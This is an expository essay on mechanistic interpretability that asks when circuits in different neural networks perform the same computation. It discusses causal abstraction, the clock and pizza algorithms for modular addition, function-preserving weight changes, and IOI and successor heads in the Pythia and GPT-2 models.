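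Geiger and colleagues describe a network that receives two pairs of shapes and classifies whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. The researchers set the network's weights by hand so that four neurons in its first layer handle the left pair and four others handle the right pair. On a base input with a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, the network outputs "false". Giving the four right-pair neurons the values they have on a source input whose right pair matches changes the output to "true", as the same change does in the algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and therefore 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two intermediate variables. The network and the algorithm gave the same output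 for all of them.

A network trained on this task is harder to analyse, because we can't tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm. The information about one pair may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a procedure that learns a rotation of the hidden layer, after which individual coordinates can match the algorithm's variables. A failed test is difficult to interpret, because the network may not use the algorithm, or the researcher may have picked the wrong neurons or rotation.

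By this standard, two networks carry out the same algorithm if the same causal model passes the test in both. The neurons that match a given variable can have different positions and weights in each network.

### How much detail an algorithm includes

An algorithm can be described in more or less detail, and two networks may match under a coarse description but not under a detailed one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly, comparing neighbouring items and swapping those that are out of order, until no swaps are needed. Their most detailed causal model has a variable for each comparison. A coarser one keeps only the state of the list after each pass. The coarsest keeps only the unsorted and sorted lists, so it fits every correct sorting method.

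Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that if researchers can choose any level of detail, any two models with the same outputs on a task share an algorithm. "Take the input and return the output" describes both models, so "same algorithm" means no more than "same output". If the description is instead the full circuit with all its weights, a model matches only itself. The mapping from neurons to the algorithm's variables needs limits too, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that allowing arbitrarily complex mappings makes the standard nearly trivial to meet.

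Sun and Toneva also tested how much models that use different algorithms differ internally. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check the result, and two look for duplicates without sorting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers of various sizes, all more than 96% accurate.

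They then compared the transformers with a score called congruity, which doesn't require knowing the algorithms. They make a variant of one model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the model's internal states are closer to the variant's or to the other model's, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

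Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding models. The score thus reflects that the four sorting algorithms share a general outline but differ in detail.

On the IOI task, congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier circuit analyses, which had found a consistent circuit within each family but different circuits across the two. However, Pythia-160m was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410m to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can only speculate about why.

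### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition has become the main test case for whether networks with the same outputs use the same algorithm. In modular addition, sums wrap round as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. They concluded that some networks used one algorithm, the "clock", and others used a different one, the "pizza".

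Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where the whole number $k$ determines how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. A network usually has several circles with different values of $k$.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30°, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them, because $\cos(u + v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$. Attention can supply the multiplication. For each possible answer $c$, the resulting logit is

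$$\cos(w_k(a + b - c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 on a clock face. Their midpoint is at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling that gives 390°, which is also 30°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. The algorithm uses absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

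Its weakness is that the midpoint may be close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are exactly at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The logit therefore has an extra factor for the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a - b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a + b - c))$$

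With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are almost opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used these formulas to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a transformer with ordinary, learned attention to one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so can't multiply its inputs. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, the logit of the correct answer should depend on the difference $a - b$. They measured this by dividing the average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A result near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85.

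They also measured how each logit responds to small changes in the vectors for $a$ and $b$. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average similarity between the two responses was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other network.

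Finally, they cut the networks down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained more than 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the clock formula explained only about 75%. With one circle, this network answered 32.8% of the problems correctly and failed completely at certain values of $a - b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The learned-attention network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on $a - b$.

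Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions and found a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other. They also found networks that seemed to combine the two, and many that used neither. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

### One geometry for both

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm after all. They looked at the feed-forward layer that follows attention, and studied all the neurons with the same $k$ as a group. Before the layer applies its nonlinear step, most of these neurons are close to the form

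$$\cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are fixed angles that differ from neuron to neuron. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equal within each neuron, a standard identity turns this into

$$(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b)\cos\varphi - (\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b)\sin\varphi$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of the two points' sum, which is twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. The group's neurons jointly encode only this one position on a disc, however many neurons there are. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are independent, the group keeps the angles of $a$ and $b$ separate, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The states don't form the circle of the clock algorithm in either case, because that would require products of the inputs.

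Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In a group of neurons from each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation and the states formed a disc, so even the supposed clock network had the geometry of a pizza.

To check whether this was typical, they trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. In both types of transformer, the two numbers were usually similar, a sign that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are nearly equal. On a distance measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the constant-attention and learned-attention networks were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. A simpler network without attention, which receives the vectors for $a$ and $b$ side by side, was 0.17 to 0.21 from both, and its states formed a torus, so the method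 can detect differences.

Some differences between the two types of transformer remain. The distance between their distributions was small but statistically significant, and the two original measures still separate them on average, although they misclassify some individual networks. The distance for the response to changes in $a$ and $b$ was 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves label a very strong difference. They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks contain an additional term that depends directly on the sum of $a$ and $b$, so attention supplies a little of the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. This suggests that the learned-attention networks mostly use the pizza algorithm, with some of the clock algorithm mixed in.

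*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) places the common algorithm at a higher level. It describes both clock and pizza networks as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after several divisions can identify it. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer. In one pizza network, a neuron with $k = 15$ that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to numbers 4 above and 4 below it. This leaves candidates about 4 apart. Other groups have other spacings, and the network outputs the candidate with the most support overall.

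Whether the two types of transformer count as the same therefore depends on the standard:

- Their outputs are the same if the output is the chosen answer, since both types can reach perfect accuracy. They differ if the output is the full set of logits. Zhong and colleagues in fact define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits, because the circuits that produce the pattern vary.
- The groups of neurons have the same role in both types, which is to narrow down the answer.
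- The algorithm is the same if "narrow down the candidates and combine the results" is enough detail. If the description has to specify whether the network adds vectors or angles, Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms, while the later work found mostly vector addition in both.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that even the network with the torus belongs with the others, because all of them map two points on a circle to the point for their sum. That is modular addition in geometric terms, so almost any network that represents numbers on circles and gets the right answers would qualify. This version of the claim therefore adds little to "same output". The disc and the torus are also different intermediate states. On a torus, a researcher could replace the information about $a$ without changing the information about $b$, but no coordinate of the disc represents $a$ alone.

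The evidence for the disc is mostly about what the first layer represents. An interchange intervention on the disc's coordinates in both types of network would test more directly whether later layers use them in the same way.

### Which standard "performs the same computation" requires

Each of the three standards can be defended. Same output is the standard in mathematics, where two networks that produce the same values compute the same function. It is the easiest to test, and it is enough for someone who only wants to predict a network's answers on familiar inputs. But by this standard, a table listing the answers to all 3,481 modular addition problems performs the same computation as a network that adds angles, and interpretability researchers study a network's internals precisely to find out which of the two it is.

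Comparing components by role fits the way researchers talk about them. A "name-mover head" is a head that does a certain job in a circuit, and the label helps predict what will go wrong if someone removes the head. But having the same role is too loose a standard for performing the same computation, because duplicate-token heads and induction heads would meet it even though they work through different steps.

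Sameness of algorithm is closest to the ordinary meaning of a computation as a process. It also supports predictions that a comparison of answers can't. If two networks are always right, their answers give no reason to expect them to fail differently when damaged. But if we know that one of them uses midpoints, we can predict that, with a single circle left, it will fail on numbers that are nearly opposite. However, we can't say whether two networks use the same algorithm until somebody specifies a level of detail.

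Performing the same computation therefore seems to require using the same algorithm, at a stated level of detail. The functional definitions Trott has in mind are less strict. A previous-token score, for example, falls under "same output" and measures only part of what an attention head does.

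## Why function is required and other correspondences are not

If a shared function were enough to make two circuits the same, researchers could ignore the other four axes. Trott considers this objection and largely accepts it, since the other axes add information but aren't required. Trott doesn't set out the reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this argument:

1. Components that do different things do not perform the same computation.
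2. Components can do the same thing while differing in position, timing, connections or weights.
3. Therefore, to perform the same computation, components must share a function, but they need not match in any of the other respects.

The argument has a gap because two components can produce the same results using different algorithms. A case shows that matching position, for example, is unnecessary only if the components follow the same steps in different positions. Some of the cases below meet this condition, but others show only that the results are the same.

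### Components that do different things

Premise 1 is hard to deny if "what a component does" means the output it produces from each possible input. Two components that take the same steps from the same input produce the same output, so if their outputs differ (by more than a change of coordinates), their steps must differ.

Premise 1 fails if a component's function is its effect on a task. Copy suppression heads work the same way in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models but have opposite effects on indirect object identification (IOI), so the premise would wrongly imply that they perform different computations.

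Behavioural tests can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a researcher copies an induction head, with all its weights, into a network that has no previous-token head. The copy turns inputs into queries, keys and outputs exactly as the original does. But the new network's residual stream lacks the information the copy matches on, so the copy will probably do badly on the induction test. The scores differ because the two heads receive different inputs. We can therefore rely on Premise 1 only when it refers to a component's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and a test score is indirect evidence about that mapping.

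### Different weights, exactly the same function

The clearest support for premise 2 comes from weight changes that provably preserve a network's function. The simplest is reordering the heads in a layer. Each layer of Pythia-14m has four heads, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are $24^6$, or about 191 million, ways to order the heads within its six layers without changing what the model computes.

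To preserve an attention layer's function in general, a reordering of its dimensions must keep each head's dimensions together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) examines a layer with two heads of four dimensions each. If the same reordering applies to queries, keys and values, the eight dimensions have 40,320 possible orders, but 39,168 of these mix dimensions from different heads and don't preserve the function in general.

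A head's weights can also change while the head stays where it is. The output of a head depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Suppose $W_V$ produces the vector (3, 1) at some token, and $M$ adds the second number to the first. The new value matrix $M W_V$ then produces (4, 1). The new output matrix $W_O M^{-1}$ subtracts the second number from the first, which restores (3, 1), and then applies $W_O$. Both matrices have changed, but the head writes the same vector to the residual stream.

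Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a similar freedom for queries and keys. A researcher can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix if a matching change to the keys cancels it. They note that some architectures restrict these changes. For example, one common method of encoding position rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so changes to the keys can cancel fewer matrices.

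These cases preserve the computation, because the altered head attends to the same tokens as before and writes the same vectors. However, they show only that the separate matrices need not match. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices, not either matrix alone. A researcher who compared these products, called OV matrices, would find an exact match between the original and altered heads.

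Rotating the residual stream changes these products as well. The simplest form of normalisation is compatible with rotation because it divides each vector by a measure of its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. *SliceGPT* (2024), which presents a method for compressing language models, uses this fact and explains how to convert networks with another common form of normalisation to this form. After a rotation $Q$, a head's OV matrix becomes $Q W_O W_V Q^{-1}$, which no longer matches the original entry by entry, although someone who knew $Q$ could undo the change.

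Two heads can differ even more than this if they only have to behave the same on the inputs that actually occur. If the residual stream never points in a certain direction, the weights that read from that direction can have any value. Two heads that differ only in those weights would attend and write identically whenever the model runs, but no change of coordinates would make their weights match.

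It is also possible to spread one head's work over two. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the identity

$$\mathrm{head}(\mathrm{QK}, \mathrm{OV}) = \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{QK}, \alpha\,\mathrm{OV}) + \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{QK}, (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{OV})$$

where QK stands for the weights that determine where the head attends, and OV for those that determine what it writes. With $\alpha = 2$, one head writes twice the original output and the other writes the original output with its sign reversed. Both attend exactly as the original did, but one promotes what the other suppresses. Neither does the original head's job, although together they do. This is awkward for a criterion that compares components one at a time, since the function survives but no single component has it. The comparison would have to allow groups of heads.

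### Do separately trained models differ in this way?

These examples don't require training a second network, so they don't show how much of the difference between two separately trained models is harmless in this way. Li and Shen tested this by blending pairs of models with the same architecture, taking weighted averages of their weights. They measured the barrier, which is how far the loss (prediction error) of the worst blend exceeds the average loss of the two originals.

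The barrier between two Pythia models with 160 million parameters was 6.28. Li and Shen applied function-preserving changes to both models, choosing those that made the blends work best, and the barrier fell to 0.18. Much of the apparent distance between the two sets of weights therefore came from arbitrary choices of coordinates. Choosing the changes that made the weights most similar lowered the barrier only to 6.04. A low barrier doesn't prove that the models have the same function, because two models can have similar losses but make different mistakes. Choosing changes by how well the blends worked also left a significantly higher barrier for OLMo-7B than for Pythia models of similar size.

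Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, made a more direct comparison in the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) and a LessWrong post based on it, *Features of SAEs are universal*. He studied nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. He used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a long list and then reconstruct the state from them. A reconstruction score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average state.

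When McCann applied one model's autoencoder to the other models, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across places in the network and was negative in most layers. He then found the rotation that best aligned the two models' states at each place. After this rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, as one would expect if each training run settles on its own arbitrary coordinates.

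The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they look for McCann's conclusion that the models have the same features up to a rotation. In a toy network he also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score may therefore show only that two sets of states have a similar overall shape. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. On this test, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so a rotation accounts for only part of the difference.

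Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, the autoencoders' feature directions already matched closely between models, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical). A random rotation in a 512-dimensional space should leave few close matches. The finding needs independent replication, and McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random.

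### Different histories, positions and connections

Two components can perform the same computation even if they didn't develop at the same point in training. A new network given all the weights of a trained model performs the same computations immediately, without any training. McCann did this with part of his toy model, a two-layer transformer that checks whether brackets match. He trained one network, copied its input and output matrices into four new ones, and kept these matrices fixed while the rest of each network trained. The matrices had developed gradually in the first network, but in the others they performed their function from the first training step.

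Unlike a copy, whose weights still come from a training run, a compiled transformer is never trained. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. If a programmer writes an instruction to fetch the previous token, Tracr builds a head that does so. This head can pass a previous-token test even though it has no developmental trajectory. Similar timing during training may still be evidence that two trained components are alike, but it can't be part of what makes their computations the same.

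McCann considered using Tracr to describe his toy model but decided against it, partly because a compiled network contains whatever its author wrote, which may differ from what training produces. Compiled networks therefore show that a function can exist without a training history, but not how often separately trained models learn it.

A head's position is just as easy to change without changing its function. If a researcher inserts a layer that adds nothing to the residual stream, every later head moves up by one layer and its relative depth usually changes, but the original heads still receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs.

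Connections are more difficult. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small transformers on a symbolic version of the IOI task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer and one head could do no better than split its probability evenly between the two names. With two heads in that layer, it solved the task perfectly. The first head adds both names to the output, and the second mostly adds the correct name and subtracts the wrong one. Roughly, then,

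$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

A model with two layers of one head each performed about as well, but its second head depended on the first. When Adhikari removed the first head's contribution from the second head's queries, accuracy dropped by about 100%. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by about 27%. The heads in the one-layer model can't depend on each other like this, because neither receives the other's output.

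Two circuits can produce the same output for every input in a task even if their internal connections differ. But they seem to take different steps, so it isn't clear that they perform the same computation, even though they share a function. This example supports premise 2 as stated for connections inside a circuit, but it doesn't close the gap in the argument.

The connections that lead away from a component are easier to vary. Suppose an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in one model, and nothing uses the output of an identical previous-token head in another. Both previous-token heads attend to the same tokens and write the same vectors, so they perform the same computation, unless being useful to another component is part of what a previous-token head does.

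### Parallels in biology and philosophy

Trott remarks, in a comparison with evolution, that different systems often "perform the same computations in different ways". Here "computation" must mean something like a task or a result, because if it meant an algorithm, the different ways would be different computations.

The same ambiguity affects a well-known result from neuroscience, which Trott cites as evidence that biological networks vary in their mechanisms. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of a small circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crustaceans. Each version had a different combination of cell properties and connection strengths, and some with widely different parameters produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. This result is stronger than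 the examples with invertible matrices in one respect, because no simple change of coordinates turns one version into another. But the similarity was in the activity of the whole circuit. A strong connection in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that each neuron or connection did the same job in every version.

Philosophers of mind call the general idea multiple realisation. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, effects and relations to other states. He argued that it can't be one particular physical state of the brain, because animals with very different nervous systems, such as humans and octopuses, can presumably feel it. Trott's view of circuits has the same form, with functions in place of mental states and weights in place of brain tissue.

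Lawrence Shapiro's objection to multiple realisation also applies here. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour open bottles in the same way, so the difference is trivial. A corkscrew with levers works differently from one without, but then it is unclear why the two should count as the same kind of thing, beyond the fact that both remove corks. Reordering heads is a trivial difference, like colour. The difference between Adhikari's two models is more like the difference in mechanism, and the more their steps differ, the weaker the case that they perform the same computation.

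Biology also has a notion of sameness that ignores function. A bat's wing and a human hand are homologous, meaning that both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor. They contain corresponding bones, although one is for flying and the other for grasping. The wings of bats and insects are analogous rather than homologous, because they serve the same purpose but evolved separately. A shared function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for homology.

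Heads that do the same thing in separately trained networks are like the wings of bats and insects, which evolved separately. But if a company continues training a model on new data, each head in the new version descends from a head in the old one. Even if such a head takes on a different function, it is still the same head in a legitimate sense that the functional criterion doesn't capture.

### Is the thesis a tautology?

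The objection that premise 1 is trivial is largely fair. If a component's function and its computation are both what it does, the premise means only that components that do different things do different things. A researcher can make the premise more informative by naming a specific test of function, but it can then be false, as with the induction head copied into a network without a previous-token head.

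Premise 2 is not a tautology, because it is possible to build a transformer in which the order of the heads matters. Trott cites one with a brain-like spatial organisation as an exception to the rule.

Even if half of the thesis is true by definition, it also has a practical implication: finding important heads in the same layer of two models, or heads that appear at the same point in training, is not enough to claim that the models share a circuit. The researcher must also test what the heads do. This rule is useful, but it can't establish whether any two real models share a function.

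### Does "same circuit" require shared structure?

McCann's toy networks show why someone might want more than a shared function. In three of the four pairs he compared, the two networks had almost identical outputs. He aligned the networks as closely as he could without changing their functions, then used the effect of ablating each of ten components in one network to predict the effect of ablating its counterpart in the other. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. A researcher who had mapped the first network and inferred that the second contained "the same circuit" would often have been wrong about which parts mattered most.

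If "same circuit" means that the parts and connections correspond, a shared function is not sufficient. It is necessary only if a circuit is defined as a subgraph that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Two circuits for different tasks then can't be the same, however similar their wiring. If a circuit is just a pattern of wiring, they can be the same, much as a wing and a hand can be the same structure, and Trott's claim that function is the minimal standard for circuit identity doesn't hold.

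### Are relations part of a function?

Induction heads raise a problem for the claim that function is the only necessary axis. Trott writes that they share a relational structure "by definition", because they belong to induction circuits, which also contain a previous-token head. If that is right, two heads must match on the relational axis as well as in function to both be induction heads.

Under Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition of an induction head, which doesn't mention previous-token heads, a head that found the right token by some other route would still qualify. Every induction head needs some relation to whatever supplies the information it matches on, but two induction heads needn't have the same relations.

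This solution doesn't work for every kind of head. An S-inhibition head steers the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, and it is hard to describe that function without mentioning the name-mover heads. For functions like this, the relational axis is necessary because the functional definition already includes it. The five axes therefore overlap, and "only function is necessary" can mean different things for different components.

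What a definition should include depends partly on what the researcher wants to find out. If an induction head is defined as working with a previous-token head, then every induction head trivially works with one. A researcher who wants to test whether induction heads in different models depend on previous-token heads has to leave them out of the definition.

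## Evidence that the same functions recur across language models

Once researchers have a functional definition, they can look for heads that meet it in any transformer. Tigges and colleagues applied several such definitions in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the main study to compare language models by what their heads do. They asked whether the circuits behind a few simple tasks stay the same as a model trains, and whether small and large models use the same ones.

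### Four tasks in one family of models

The Pythia models come in many sizes and were all trained on the same text. Their developers saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training on about 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using tasks that earlier researchers had studied in other models.

| Task | Example | Correct preference | Corrupted version |
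|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | "Mary" replaces the second "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Numbers above 32 over the rest | "01" replaces "32" |
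| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "key" replaces "keys" |

To find a circuit, they estimated how much corrupting each connection would change the model's performance. They used a fast approximation because testing connections one at a time would have taken too long for so many checkpoints. They then built circuits from the connections with the largest estimated effects and looked for the smallest one with a faithfulness of at least 80%.

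Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. These correlations are based on only six Pythia sizes. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does.

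Tigges and colleagues suggest that in larger models more heads take on the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised. If so, a researcher who compares heads one to one will miss some matches.

### Tracking the IOI algorithm

For IOI, the task with the best-understood circuit, they also checked whether the models use the same algorithm. They first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160m at the end of training, going backwards from the logits as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. The circuit has three steps:

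1. Induction heads signal that "John" is a repeat. In the larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads do this too.
2. S-inhibition heads pass the signal on to the name-mover heads.
3. Name-mover heads raise the logit of "Mary", and copy suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

For each step, they used path patching to measure how much of the effect comes from heads of the expected types:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{total effect of the heads that pass the tests for this step}}{\text{total effect of all heads that could act at this step}}$$

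The ratio counts each effect by its absolute size, whether the effect helps or hurts. If the heads that feed into the name-mover heads have effects that add up to 4, and S-inhibition heads account for 2.4 of this, the ratio for the second step is 60%.

The researchers tested for most head types with the scores and cut-offs described earlier, but they used a causal test for S-inhibition heads. When they removed position information from a head's output, the logit difference had to fall, and the name-mover heads had to attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".

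Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learns the task. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not change dramatically in any model.

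### Heads that lose their function

The heads that carry out these steps did change. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it up. Layers are numbered from 0, so this function moved from the middle of the 12-layer network to its last layer. Someone who had found the successor head halfway through training and checked only that head at the end would have concluded that the function had disappeared.

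This is good evidence that a function can outlast the component that performs it, even within a single training run. It is less clear why one head takes over from another. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that the model compensates for lost components as backup heads do, but they did not test this. They also found that circuits in larger models kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, so the replacements in Pythia-160m may overstate how much circuits change in larger models.

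### Is the stability built in?

Tigges and colleagues reclassify the heads at every checkpoint using the same tests. The ratio stays high only if heads of the expected types do most of the work, because heads that fail the tests still count in the denominator. In the example above, if half the work of the S-inhibition heads shifted to heads of an unknown type, the ratio would drop from 60% to 30%. This is a safeguard against finding a stable algorithm only because the tests look for the same types of head each time.

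Some of the stability may still come from the method:

- With a cut-off of 10%, a head whose copy score fell from 95% to 15% would still count as a name-mover head, so a function could weaken a lot without lowering the ratio.
- In the first step, a head only needs an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. Some heads in any model will meet this condition, and they will account for part of the effect by chance. The researchers give no figure for how high the ratio would be with arbitrarily chosen heads.
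- They start measuring only once every type of head is present, so the ratios can't reveal that a model used a different algorithm earlier on.
- A ratio of 55% leaves 45% of the effect to heads that nobody has classified, and these could change their behaviour completely without affecting the result.

The known types of attention head therefore still perform much of the computation, which is a weaker finding than the whole algorithm staying the same.

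Some evidence also suggests that the types are real, and that researchers don't see name-mover heads only because Wang and colleagues taught them to. *Beyond Patching* (2026) groups heads in GPT-2 small by which tasks they matter for, without starting from the IOI circuit. It finds seven heads specific to IOI, six of which belong to the original circuit: three S-inhibition heads, two name-mover heads and a backup name-mover head. For induction heads, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that heads with the typical attention pattern are more strongly connected, through their weights, to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers are. The attention test doesn't measure these connections, so it seems to pick out a real kind of head.

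### Do GPT-2 and Pythia have the same IOI circuit?

Comparing Pythia models is a fairly easy test, because they share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results apply to other families. GPT-2 small is a harder case. Its IOI circuit has the same three steps as the one in Pythia-160m, but the Pythia-160m circuit has no duplicate-token heads, and its copy suppression heads help with the task instead of hurting performance as they do in GPT-2 small.

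The missing duplicate-token heads are the smaller problem, because induction heads send the same signal and so the step is still there. Their absence matters only if "same circuit" requires every type of component to match, rather than just the same steps at this level of detail.

Copy suppression is harder to dismiss, even though the heads pass the same functional test in both models. In Pythia, they provide a second way to get the answer right that doesn't depend on the S-inhibition heads. A researcher who knew only the GPT-2 circuit would expect a Pythia model to do better after its copy suppression heads were ablated, but it would do worse. In this case, knowing that individual heads share a function isn't enough to predict even the direction of the effect.

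The two models therefore seem to share an outline of the algorithm and most of the types of head, but not the whole circuit. That fits the low congruity scores that Sun and Toneva found between the two families. Even a single model may not have just one IOI circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* creates several variants of the IOI task and extracts a circuit for each. In all three models studied, some pairs of variants had circuits that could not explain the model's behaviour on each other's variant. A researcher who uses one variant for GPT-2 and another for Pythia might mistake a difference between sentences for a difference between models.

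### Successor heads in three families

Successor heads are a simpler case because one head does most of the incrementing. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the succession score and tested heads on numbers up to 200, number words, days, months, letters and a few similar series. In the original version of the score, the right answer only has to score higher than the other items in its own series, and a successor head is one that passes on more than half of all the items. The study found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

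A model could fail to reach this cut-off. A head that wrote random values would pass about one time in seven on a given day of the week and about one time in 200 on a given number, so it would have almost no chance of passing on more than half of the items. However, numerals make up roughly two-thirds of the basic list, so a head that could increment only numerals would still qualify. Two successor heads therefore needn't handle the same series.

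Gould and colleagues also have evidence about how the heads work, mostly from the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B. The model represents numbers partly by their last digit. One feature is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". When the researchers took the representation of "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in general, and they failed for days and letters.

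"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" reports similar number features in different language models. If that holds up, successor heads in different model families read similar information as well as getting similar test scores. But the detailed editing experiments concern a single head, so the evidence for a shared algorithm is much weaker than the evidence for a shared function.

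On ordinary text, succession accounted for only about 38% of that head's reduction in prediction error. The head also helped to complete acronyms, for example, by predicting a final letter that matched the word it attended to. Two successor heads can therefore have quite different effects on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues describe their finding as a weak form of universality, which seems right.

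### Other languages and other tasks

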